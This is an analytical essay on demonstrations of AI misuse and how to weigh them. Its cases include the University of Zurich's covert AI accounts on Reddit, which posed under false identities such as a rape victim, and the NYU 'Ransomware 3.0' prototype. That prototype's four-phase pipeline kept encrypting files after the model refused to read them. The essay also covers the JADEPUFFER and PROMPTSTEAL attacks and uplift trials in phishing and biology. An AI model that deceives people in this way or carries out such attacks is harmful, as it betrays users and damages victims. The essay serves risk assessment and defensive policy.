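# Proof-of-concept demonstrations of AI misuse and how AI companies should treat them

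## What counts as a misuse demonstration

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports four studies in which researchers instructed an AI chatbot to argue people into believing conspiracy theories, which it did effectively. The participants knew they were talking to a machine, and the consent form warned them that some of what they heard might be inaccurate. Everyone the chatbot had tried to mislead went through a corrective debriefing before leaving.

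A *misuse demonstration* is a working example, built to show a risk, of someone using an AI system for a harmful purpose. The practice comes from computer security, where researchers write "proof-of-concept" attacks because a company can dismiss a written warning more easily than a program that runs. Researchers have since tested AI systems in a similar way on propaganda, phishing, ransomware and biological weapons. AI companies then have to decide what each example proves, how fast to act on it, and how to treat the person who built it, who has often broken their terms of use to do so.

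In this definition, "working" excludes essays and forecasts about what criminals might do. "For a harmful purpose" excludes systems that fail an honest user, such as a chatbot that invents a court case for a lawyer. "Built to show a risk" excludes crime. This last condition causes the most problems, because outsiders can rarely check a motive and a well-meant test can still hurt someone.

### Neighbouring notions

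AI companies use *safeguards*, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans, to keep their models from helping with harm. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should have blocked. Someone who reports a jailbreak has shown that a safeguard failed, but may not know whether the help was useful. A misuse demonstration shows a harmful task being completed with the model's help. It may not need a jailbreak if the model never refuses or each request looks innocent by itself.

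In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI product will read, such as a web page or an email, and the product then acts against its own user. Misuse differs in that the user is the wrongdoer. Companies treat the two very differently. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 18% addressed AI security. Where policies took a position, they accepted reports of prompt injection 71% of the time, of harmful output 45% and of jailbreaks 27%. Whether anyone at a company has to read a report can therefore depend on how it is classified.

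A misuse demonstration differs from a laboratory's capability test in the question it addresses. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the study of malicious use into plausibility (can the system do this at all?), performance (how well?) and observed use (does anybody do it in practice?). One success establishes plausibility, which is all a misuse demonstration has to show. Capability tests mostly measure performance, including quality, robustness, cost and improvement over other methods. That improvement, called *model uplift*, is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with the other tools they already have. Some projects do both, since an experiment with participants can show that a chatbot misleads people and also measure how much.

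A misuse demonstration differs from a real incident in that it has no victims. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, hosts an automated monitor of AI harms that includes an example of each. The OECD's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) describes ransomware (software that locks or destroys data to extort money) controlled by a language model. It broke in through a weakness in a tool called Langflow, stole credentials, and encrypted or deleted live database records without human intervention. The OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) covers a university's prototype, which the monitor labelled a hazard because it had harmed nobody. Yet the monitor automatically labelled two of the five news articles about the prototype as incidents, which suggests that descriptions of demonstrations and real attacks can be hard to tell apart.

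Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a shared system of reporting AI problems, give definitions of the words at issue:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a stated or unstated policy on an AI system's safety, security or other unwanted effects |
| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident; the usual word among safety engineers |
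| Vulnerability | The same core meaning as hazard; the usual word among security professionals, for threats to software |
| Incident | A real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or policy violations |

Flaw is the broadest of these terms and covers problems whether or not harm has occurred or was intended. A misuse demonstration is evidence, usually of a flaw, and is not itself any of the four. Under the table's definitions, a policy can be unstated, so a chatbot that gives harmful help has a flaw even if no written rule mentions that kind of help. An incident can also consist of a policy violation alone, so on a literal reading, a researcher who coaxes one forbidden answer out of a chatbot and shows it to nobody has caused an incident. This makes "incident" too broad a term to separate demonstrations from real misuse.

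### A scale of realism

Demonstrations differ in how much of the real harm they reproduce. From the least realistic to the most:

1. **An answer extracted from a chatbot.** The security firm Alice tested commercial chatbots on extremism and on chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A result of this kind is text. Whether the text is correct, whether a search engine would have supplied it, and whether anyone could act on it all remain open.
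2. **One working component.** A tester gets a model to write a phishing email that fools a filter, or a script that encrypts files on a spare computer. The part works, but an attacker would still need the others.
3. **A full pipeline in a closed laboratory.** A *pipeline* is a chain of automated steps, some done by a model, that together carry out a task from start to finish. The New York University prototype, Ransomware 3.0, belongs here, and according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* it was good enough for the security firm ESET to take it for criminal work.
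4. **A test on consenting people or real suppliers.** The conspiracy studies are of this type. So is *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), in which people agreed to talk with an AI agent that had a hidden incentive, and learned at the end what the incentive was. With a supplier, the tester places an order under a cover story to see whether the seller's checks catch it, and keeps the goods out of dangerous hands.
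5. **Use against real victims.** JADEPUFFER is an example. This is no longer a demonstration, whatever its makers say about their reasons.

More realistic demonstrations give stronger evidence and usually put more people at risk. The scale does not measure severity, because one correct answer about a pathogen could do more harm than a complete pipeline for sending spam.

### Who builds them

Academics want a finding that other researchers will accept, so they tend to make their demonstrations realistic and publish them. Security firms sell protection, so an alarming result also serves as advertising. Journalists want a story the public can follow, such as a company breaking its own promise. Campaign groups want to change a law or a company policy. Government auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office, which runs covert tests, want to know whether written controls work in practice.

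AI companies want to find problems before release and fix them privately. Their own staff know the systems best, as Goldstein and Sastry point out, but may lack expertise in a particular threat. Employees who believe the company wants to release a system also have a reason to play down its risks or avoid looking for new ones. Outside contractors bring wider knowledge, but a non-disclosure agreement may deter them from speaking publicly. Outsiders gain most from a dramatic success, so they tend to have the opposite bias to insiders, who may prefer a dull result.

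### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to change their mind. A poster who reconsiders awards the reply a "delta". The team didn't tell users or moderators about the accounts until it had finished.

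The researchers' draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a pipeline in which models drafted sixteen replies to each post, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account published the winner. For some posts, a model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Replies that used such a profile earned a delta (the forum's marker for a changed view) 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies without one, 9% for replies from a model trained on previously successful comments, and 3% for human commenters.

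These figures are weaker than they look. The team commented on 1,061 posts but counted only 478, because it discarded every post that somebody later deleted. The gap between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error, so profiling the users, the most intrusive step, made no measurable difference. The team also warned in its abstract that bots could blend seamlessly into online communities, since no user had voiced suspicion. But it told the forum that 21 of its original 34 accounts were hidden from other users within two weeks, as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

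The accounts' false identities upset people most. One posed as a rape victim, one as a trauma counsellor, and one as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some personal, professional or social identity.

The team began its defence with the importance of the subject, and others gave that argument some support. Logan MacGregor, a moderator who told Ho of feeling violated, also said the researchers were right about the challenge AI poses. Angeliki Kerasidou, an Oxford bioethicist, accepted that high social value can justify deception in research, but called informed consent a cornerstone of ethical work.

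The researchers' argument depends on their next premise, that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people who have agreed to an experiment do not behave like people who suspect nothing. This conflates not knowing that one is in a study with not knowing that a machine in the study is trying to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) separated the two in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid 3,160 volunteers to use a custom-built chatbot and, for some of them, told it to argue covertly against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

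That result suggests that artificial settings do mislead, by a factor of about ten in this case, so the Zurich team had good reason to want realism. But Velez and colleagues achieved realism with people who had enrolled. A defender can still object that a private assistant differs from a stranger in a public debate, and that the Zurich team's question could only be studied in that setting. Even then, the team could have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The moderators said they would have refused this study. Expecting a refusal may explain why nobody asked, but the team still lacked permission.

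The researchers also called the study low-risk. A team member had reviewed every comment, and the researchers said in a reply quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* that the capabilities were "already easily accessible to anyone". The university at first agreed that the risks were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed, saying that manipulating people through deception and without consent is not low risk and had visibly done harm. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University said the forum may stop working if members can no longer trust that they are debating people, a harm that reviewing individual comments could not catch.

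Last, the team said that an ethics committee had approved its approach. The committee had advised that participants "should be informed as much as possible" and that the team should fully follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. According to the moderators' announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the researchers later switched from the values-based arguments the committee had seen to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. The university issued the lead researcher a formal warning. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university has also said that this person had left before the study began. The team eventually apologised and withheld its results.

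The experiment belongs with use against real victims, even though the team ran it to expose a risk. The risk was that hidden AI accounts could manipulate members of an online community, and the team's accounts actually did this, on a small scale, rather than simulating it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the experiment as an incident. The experiment also falls short of *good-faith research*, which means testing done to improve safety or security, in a way designed to avoid harm. The team's aim fits that definition, but its design does not, because a reviewer could remove a hateful sentence while every comment that passed still deceived its reader.

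A demonstration becomes misuse when the harm it warns of reaches people who have not agreed to bear it. Missing consent alone is not enough. A seller who receives a tester's fake order has not agreed to be tricked, but the feared harm, an attack with the goods, never happens. Someone might object that the real danger is thousands of accounts swaying an election, and that thirteen accounts on a debating forum come nowhere near that. This is a fair point about the political danger, but it does little to address the harm to a user who believed an invented rape survivor.

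### Hosted and open-weight models

The Zurich pipeline used two kinds of model, which gave their makers very different options for responding. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are hosted on servers controlled by OpenAI and Anthropic or their partners. On learning of the experiment, either company could have closed the accounts, added a filter, retrained the model or withdrawn it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download and run, so Meta cannot change or withdraw the copies. Alice, which has a commercial interest because it sells protection, says that a user can strip the safeguards from such a model within minutes on a cheap laptop.

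One company can be in both positions. The New York University prototype used GPT-OSS:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, according to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*. OpenAI can build stronger safeguards into its next release and warn defenders, but the copies already on other people's machines will keep working as before.

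## What a working demonstration proves

The New York University prototype showed that an open-weight model can run most of a ransomware attack on a laboratory computer. Separate evidence is needed for each of three further claims that readers often infer from such a result: that the attack would usually work, that the model gives criminals something they lacked, and that criminals are already carrying out such attacks.

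| Claim | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | An AI system can carry out the harmful task or help with it | One success that others can check |
| Reliability | It succeeds often | Repeated runs under realistic conditions, with the failures counted |
| Model uplift | People can do more with it than with the tools they already have | A comparison with people or programs that lack it |
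| Real use | People are doing this to victims | Traces of actual attacks, such as logs, recovered files or victims' reports |

One successful demonstration shows that a misuse is possible, but it doesn't show that the model can do it reliably, because the success may be luck. Even a reliable model may provide little uplift. A chatbot that writes a usable phishing email every time adds little for a criminal who already has a good template. A tool that offers real uplift may still go unused, since criminals who earn enough with old methods have little reason to switch.

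Evidence of real misuse shows that the misuse is possible, provided the investigators are right about what the AI system did. It doesn't show whether the system works reliably or provides uplift, because criminals also adopt tools that work badly.

### What the New York University team measured

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, began at the point where an attacker has already got a program onto the victim's machine. Their program carried written instructions for a language model, which wrote the malicious code afresh during each attack. No person took part after the launch. The pipeline had four phases:

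1. Reconnaissance: survey the machine and list the user's files.
2. Leverage: pick out the sensitive files and read them.
3. Launch: choose between copying the files to the attacker, encrypting them and destroying them, then do it.
4. Notification: write a ransom note that mentions what the attack found.

The team tried this on a Windows personal computer, a Linux company server and a small computer standing in for an industrial controller. For each environment, it prepared ten collections of 200 to 500 files and planted ten sensitive files in each collection. The team used two open-weight models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B. It left out hosted models partly because their providers block such requests and may suspend the account.

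The table gives the share of runs in which each step succeeded. A range covers the three environments.

| Step | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the machine | 100% | 90–100% |
| List the files | 100% | 100% |
| Pick out sensitive files | 90–100% | 70% |
| Read their contents | 10–40% | 90–100% |
| Choose the attack | 100% | 100% |
| Copy files out (personal computer) | 70% | 50% |
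| Encrypt files (server) | 90% | 80% |
| Destroy files (controller) | 100% | 90% |
| Write the ransom note | 100% | 100% |

The larger model was better at spotting sensitive files, but its worst result came from a safeguard, because it often refused to open them. The smaller model refused less. In one server run that the team followed closely, the larger model refused to read the files, but the pipeline encrypted them anyway. The refusal only made the ransom note less personal. The team used no jailbreak, so these refusals were the main resistance the models offered.

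Some of the figures conflict. Raz and colleagues define success at picking out files as finding all ten, so the larger model's 100% on the controller should mean it missed none. But they also report that it found 48% of the planted files there, so the table probably uses a looser definition of success. Their text also gives 65% for copying files out, but the two figures in the table average 60%.

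The smaller model's encryption code was correct in only one of the eight runs in which the code worked at all. Raz and colleagues say that an attacker could usually allow for the mistakes when unlocking the files, but that in rare cases the files might be unrecoverable. A victim who learned that their files were unrecoverable would have no reason to pay.

A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Raz and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $0.70 at GPT-5's prices. But they did not test GPT-5, and they say hosted providers block this sort of work, so the figure only indicates how little computing the attack needs. An attacker with an open-weight model would pay for hardware and electricity instead.

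The experiment shows that the part of an attack it covers is possible. Raz and colleagues note that it leaves out breaking in, gaining wider control of the machine, evading security software, spreading to other computers and negotiating payment. A criminal would have to find other ways to do several of these.

### What a handful of runs can show

Suppose an attack succeeds with the same probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that all *n* runs succeed is then *pⁿ*, so a perfect record is unlikely if *p* is low. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that gives a perfect record less than a 5% chance. Setting *pⁿ* = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives 0.05^(1/*n*), the 95% one-sided lower bound on the success rate.

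| Perfect record | Success rate is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 5% |
| 3 out of 3 | 37% |
| 10 out of 10 | 74% |
| 29 out of 29 | 90% |
| 59 out of 59 | 95% |

One success in one run shows almost nothing about how reliable an attack is. The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests have this limitation, because its auditors ran them once per platform. Ten successes in ten runs are far more informative, though an attack that fails a quarter of the time could still produce them.

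When some runs fail, finding the lower bound on the success rate takes a slightly longer calculation of the same type. The larger model encrypted files in nine of ten server runs, which gives a lower bound of 61%. The smaller one copied files out in five of ten, which gives 22%.

These bounds hold only if the tester reports every attempt. If a tester succeeds once in twenty tries and publishes only the success, the lower bound will appear to be 5%, when the full record gives 0.3%. The bounds also apply only to the conditions of the test. Raz and colleagues built all thirty file collections themselves, so more runs on those collections would not show how well the pipeline works on a real company's network.

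It is just as easy to read too much into failures. At 95% confidence, one failed attempt rules out only success rates above 95%, and ten failures in a row rule out only rates above 26%. So a company that tries a reported attack a few times without success has not shown that the report was wrong.

How much reliability matters depends on the consequences of failure. At a 5% success rate, sixty independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone sending emails can easily make that many attempts, but the same success rate would be much less attractive to an attacker whose every failure wasted weeks of laboratory work or alerted the police.

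### Marginal risk, step by step

More runs of the same prototype would improve the estimate of its reliability but would not measure model uplift, which requires a comparison. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out what a full comparison involves for open-weight models. It uses the term *marginal risk* for the additional risk to society beyond that of existing technology, hosted models or some other baseline. Marginal risk is broader than model uplift, because a tool can help attackers a good deal and still add little risk if defenders already catch what it produces.

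Their framework has six steps. Ransomware 3.0 gets through some of them:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the harm, the way an attacker would cause it, and the attacker's identity and resources. Raz and colleagues name opportunists working alone or in small groups, organised criminals, and state-aligned saboteurs.
2. Describe the existing risk. Ransomware was a large business before language models. Raz and colleagues report that one group, LockBit, carried out 44% of ransomware attacks worldwide in 2022, and that gangs lease ready-made ransomware to other criminals.
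3. Describe the existing defences. Many security products look for known malicious code, and Raz and colleagues expect these to struggle with a model that writes different code each time. They did not run the prototype against a defended company network.
4. Show the marginal risk. This is the main gap. Raz and colleagues argue that automation removes the cost of skilled staff and so makes small victims worth attacking. That is plausible, but they did not compare their pipeline with a leased kit on cost, speed or success.
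5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt. The team suggests monitoring access to sensitive files, planting decoy files, and restricting which language models a company's machines may contact. The first two would also help against ordinary ransomware.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The largest assumption is that the attacker has already broken in.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not mean the studies were flawed. A study's findings can be sound without showing an increase in risk.

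They also assessed the marginal risk of open-weight models in two cases. They judged it low for automated searches for software weaknesses, since attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Image-editing software had long made such pictures possible, but an open-weight model adapted to one person's face let non-experts produce them, and defences looked weak. Both harms had been possible for years, so possibility alone could not distinguish the two cases.

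The choice of baseline can change how much risk a model appears to add. An open-weight model that can run ransomware may add substantial risk compared with a world without language models, but almost none compared with the open-weight models already on people's computers. A developer could truthfully say at every release that its new model adds almost no risk over existing ones, even as the total risk kept rising. An analyst therefore needs to report both comparisons, or at least say which one the conclusion depends on.

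### Phishing tests with comparison groups

Experiments on people can supply the comparison that Ransomware 3.0 lacks. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a test of personalised phishing, in which an attacker researches the target and writes an email to suit. The researchers built a tool that gathered information about each person, drew up a profile and wrote the message. They divided 101 participants among four kinds of email and counted how many people clicked the link:

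| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated with AI | 54% |
| AI with a person checking or steering | 56% |

About half the people who received the AI system's emails clicked. Without other groups for comparison, a reader might credit the AI system with all of those clicks. Far fewer people clicked in the control group, which received a generic email, but the AI system's emails were both machine-written and personalised, so either difference could explain the gain. Personalised emails from human experts did as well as the AI system's, so personalisation probably accounts for most of it.

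The model's uplift is the labour it saves. An expert has to research every target, which the tool did automatically. That would matter most to a criminal who wanted to send personalised emails to thousands of people and could not afford to hire experts. The click rates do not measure this saving, which would require comparing the time or cost per victim.

The groups were also small, with around 25 people each if the researchers divided them about equally. The gap between 12% and 54% is too wide to be plausibly due to chance, but the tie between the machine and the experts is much less certain. With groups of that size, the true difference could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. "On par with human experts" is therefore a fair description of the result, though it only roughly describes the underlying abilities.

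Some researchers avoid sending deceptive emails to people for ethical reasons. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a study in which one group rated three AI-written phishing emails and another rated three real ones from an archive of reported attacks. Each group also saw two harmless emails. The study measured how suspicious the messages seemed, because the researchers considered a direct test on targeted individuals too ethically fraught. This protects participants but provides somewhat weaker evidence, since people who are rating emails pay attention to them and may notice something they would miss on a busy morning.

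### Trials of novices in biology

Nobody can ethically test the full harm of a biological weapon, and making one is difficult partly because it takes skilled manual work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people on laboratory tasks that stand in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet only or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The people judging the results did not know who had used a model.

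In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The models made no significant difference on the preregistered measure.

Other results from the trial leave room for some uplift:

- At growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.
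- When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models got through 21 of them.
- Pooling the tasks in an analysis that they had not planned beforehand, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed an effect that mattered, but it does make a very large effect unlikely for these models and these novices. The models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were turned off, so they don't explain the weak result.

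*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published the same month, reports a much larger effect from a trial that took place entirely on computers. Novices with ordinary internet access answered about 5% of questions correctly, and those who also had models answered more than 17% correctly. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number appears to be a ratio of odds. The ratio of the percentages is about 3.4. On long written questions about virology, however, the group without models scored higher, at 0.582 compared with 0.534.

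The two trials are compatible, because a model can help a novice answer a question about a procedure without giving them the skill to carry it out. Hong and colleagues found that participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single model, which fits a task where people need to see what someone's hands are doing. A demonstration in which a chatbot gives correct laboratory advice is therefore weak evidence that the person receiving it could finish the work.

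Null results go out of date faster than positive ones. Hong and colleagues ran their trial between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Some of their participants' difficulties were specific to the models of the time, which often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A later model that makes fewer such mistakes could produce a different result with the same novices. A null result is evidence about the models tested, used by those people with that amount of training, and it becomes a weaker guide to the models currently available with each new release.

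A finding that a model does help stays valid longer, at least for open-weight models, because anyone with a copy can keep using the model. The finding can still lose its importance if defences improve or other tools become as useful.

Earlier studies give a hint of how quickly this happens. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Two years later, the computer-based trial found a large advantage on most of its tests. The tasks differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but a company that still relied on the 2024 results would be taking a considerable risk.

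### PromptLock, and what criminals did

Investigators provide the evidence about real use, and they can mistake a demonstration for a crime. During final testing, the New York University team uploaded its program to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files with many antivirus products and lets security firms examine the files. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that researchers at the security firm ESET found the program there and did not know it came from academic research. They could tell only that somebody in the United States had uploaded it. According to Md Raz, the lead author, no major antivirus product had flagged it.

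On 27 August 2025 ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware" and named it PromptLock. The announcement called the program a proof of concept, and ESET noted in its longer account that nobody had seen it in an actual attack. But a reader who stopped at the headline could easily have thought it had been used in one.

The New York University researchers then contacted ESET and took credit. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from the university's engineering school, NYU Tandon, dates this to two days after the announcement. ESET's correction is dated 3 September. The company still described PromptLock as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is defensible if "case" means a program but misleading if it means a crime. According to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, the program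 would not work outside a laboratory.

Two months later Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) listed five malicious programs with AI features. It marked PromptLock and one other as experimental and three as "observed in operations":

- PROMPTSTEAL asked a language model for commands that would collect documents and system information, then ran them. APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine.
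- QUIETVAULT stole login credentials from software developers and used AI tools already on the victim's machine to look for more.
- FRUITSHELL gave attackers remote control of a computer. Its AI feature was text meant to mislead security products that use language models.

NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* presents the report as confirmation that attackers "are now creating similar malware". PROMPTSTEAL does resemble the prototype in *Ransomware 3.0*, since it also had a model write commands during an attack. But Google identified PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025 and the paper appeared in August, so the Russian group cannot have got the idea from it. Google also gives no evidence that the prototype influenced anyone else on the list. The sequence suggests that academics and attackers reached similar ideas independently.

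Reports of real use became more substantial in 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a criminal group that had planned mass attacks through a previously unknown software weakness. Google had high confidence that the group had used an AI model to find and exploit the weakness. The evidence was the textbook formatting, long explanatory notes and invented severity score in the group's code. Google reported the weakness to the software's maker and may have prevented the attacks.

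Then in July the security firm Sysdig described JADEPUFFER, the ransomware attack that an AI agent ran against a real database. ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* adds that a person chose the victim, set up the infrastructure and found the credentials for breaking in. The New York University team had left similar parts of an attack out of its prototype. JADEPUFFER also worked badly as extortion, because the agent locked the data with a random key in a way that nobody could have reversed, even if the victim had paid.

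The Decoder pointed out that neither the victim, the police nor another security firm had confirmed the account at the time, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks.

Even an investigator with good records may be unable to settle whether a model took part. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu analysed a ransomware attack on a group of UK schools for the security firm Bitdefender in November 2026. In one sequence the attacker completely rewrote a failed command in 47 seconds, about as long as earlier attempts with small changes or none had taken. A person would probably have needed longer. Gaps between separate tasks lasted minutes, as if somebody were reading and deciding what to do next. Baciu concluded that a person and a model had shared the work, but could not identify the model or rule out that someone was copying text back and forth by hand.

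The evidence for real use is often indirect, and much of it comes from firms with something to sell, so each case calls for some caution. But proven cases are so hard to obtain that the lack of one is not strong evidence that nothing is happening.

### The objection that demonstrations create hype

Sceptics worry that the public will mistake a demonstration that an attack is possible for evidence of real use, and that defenders will then spend money on the wrong threat. PromptLock gives some support to the first worry. Raz told CyberScoop that "the fact that it was presented as in the wild really made coverage widespread", and regarded the accidental discovery as a stroke of luck. The attention was useful to people who wanted better defences, but it rested partly on the mistaken belief that PromptLock was being used in real attacks.

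Sceptics can point to *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Sloan School of Management working paper whose subtitle put the share of ransomware attacks driven by AI at 80%. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells security products. Gooding (2025) reported that the paper cited US government advisories as evidence although none of them mentioned AI. According to Techzine, other critics could not tell how the authors had established that AI was involved in any given attack. MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

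The episode shows how easily an alarming number can spread, but it is weak evidence against demonstrations. The working paper dates from April 2025, four months before PromptLock became public, and its central claim was about real-world use of AI. The authors built nothing to support that claim. The paper lacked a credible way to identify AI in the attacks it counted, and better demonstrations would not have provided one.

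Kevin Beaumont, the security researcher who led the criticism, made a stronger argument from experience. In remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he said that the firms called in after attacks keep finding the same causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". This was a persuasive reply to the 80% figure, but it is incomplete as a general test because it covers only how attackers get in, and a pipeline like Ransomware 3.0 starts after that point. An attacker could enter with a stolen password and leave the rest to a model. JADEPUFFER, reported eight months later, looks much like this.

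Defenders of early demonstrations say that waiting for victims is a worse way to make policy. Raz described the project to CyberScoop as a test of whether a threat that had not "yet been discovered in the wild" was feasible. Defenders reason that evidence of real use arrives only after someone has been harmed, and often stays disputed even then. They also reason that defences take time to build, so a company that starts after the first confirmed victim won't have them ready in time for the next ones. Both premises seem right.

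Not every demonstration justifies a drastic response. Sceptics and defenders disagree mostly about how much is lost by acting on a threat that never arrives, and that depends on the response. Decoy files and alerts on sensitive data are cheap and also catch ordinary criminals, so proof that an attack is possible is enough to justify them. Withdrawing a model or blocking a whole subject takes something away from legitimate users. Before doing either, a company should normally also want evidence that the attack works reliably and that the model adds to what attackers could do without it.

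A company may need to act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is severe. It can wait for better evidence about a slightly more convincing spam email, because it can correct a late response. But if a tool might help someone produce a dangerous pathogen, the first clear evidence of real use could be an outbreak.

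## What publishing a demonstration gives to attackers

Attackers read the same papers as defenders. *Publication uplift* is how much more attackers can do because somebody published a demonstration. It is separate from model uplift, since a model can help criminals a great deal even if they learn nothing new from a paper about it. For instance, the Russian group behind PROMPTSTEAL was already using a language model to generate commands before the paper on Ransomware 3.0 appeared.

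### Idea, proof, method and tool

A publication can give attackers up to four things. The *idea* is that someone could use an AI system for a particular harm. The *proof* is that somebody tried it and it worked. The *method* is the steps a reader could follow and where they tend to fail. The *tool* is something that runs, such as a program or a trained model. Someone who read only the headlines about Ransomware 3.0 got the idea and the proof.

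How much each part helps depends on who is reading:

| Part | Novice | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Almost nothing, since a novice can't act on it | Something, if nobody in the group had thought of it | Usually nothing, since it employs people to think of such things |
| Proof | Little | A lot, because it shows that the effort can pay off | Some help in choosing between projects |
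| Method | Some, if a model can explain the hard parts | The most | Saved time |
| Tool | The most | Saved labour | Saved labour, and fewer clues to who attacked if many others use the same tool |

The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have worked it out themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A strong scientific insight helps experts who had almost reached it, code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps those who couldn't afford to train one.

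Proof that a scheme works is more useful to attackers than it may seem. A criminal group with two programmers can't pursue every scheme it thinks of, and most schemes fail. Learning that one of them works lets the group avoid wasting time and money on ones that fail. Researchers can withhold other details, but they can't publish a demonstration without revealing that the scheme works.

AI systems are also making it easier to turn a published method into a working tool. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues gave three AI systems technical reports of 209 publicly known software flaws and asked for a working attack on each. The systems succeeded on 161, 167 and 201 of them. An attack counted if it reproduced the visible signs of the fault, which is easier than breaking into a defended network. Even so, publishing a careful description while keeping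 the code private now gives less protection than it did a few years ago.

### The factors on each side

In 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-writing model, but at first released it only in part for fear of misuse. Critics objected with arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish flaws once the software's maker has had time to fix them. After this dispute, Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether those arguments apply to AI.

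In assessing what attackers gain from publication, Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other. They exclude the argument that a rival researcher will soon publish the same thing, and want researchers to ask instead which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. Ignoring the rival is a mistake when forecasting the effect of a single paper, because if the rival publishes a month later, withholding the paper delays attackers by only a month. It makes sense as a rule, though, since every researcher in a field can point to someone else who is about to publish.

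To use a published demonstration, attackers have to notice it and understand it, and they may need equipment or skills that the publication doesn't supply. Defensive work can help them too. "Defending Against Neural Fake News" introduced Grover, a model that writes fake news, and found that its articles were harder to detect once the researchers had removed every one their detector caught. Someone with a free copy of the detector could use it the same way to select the fakes it misses.

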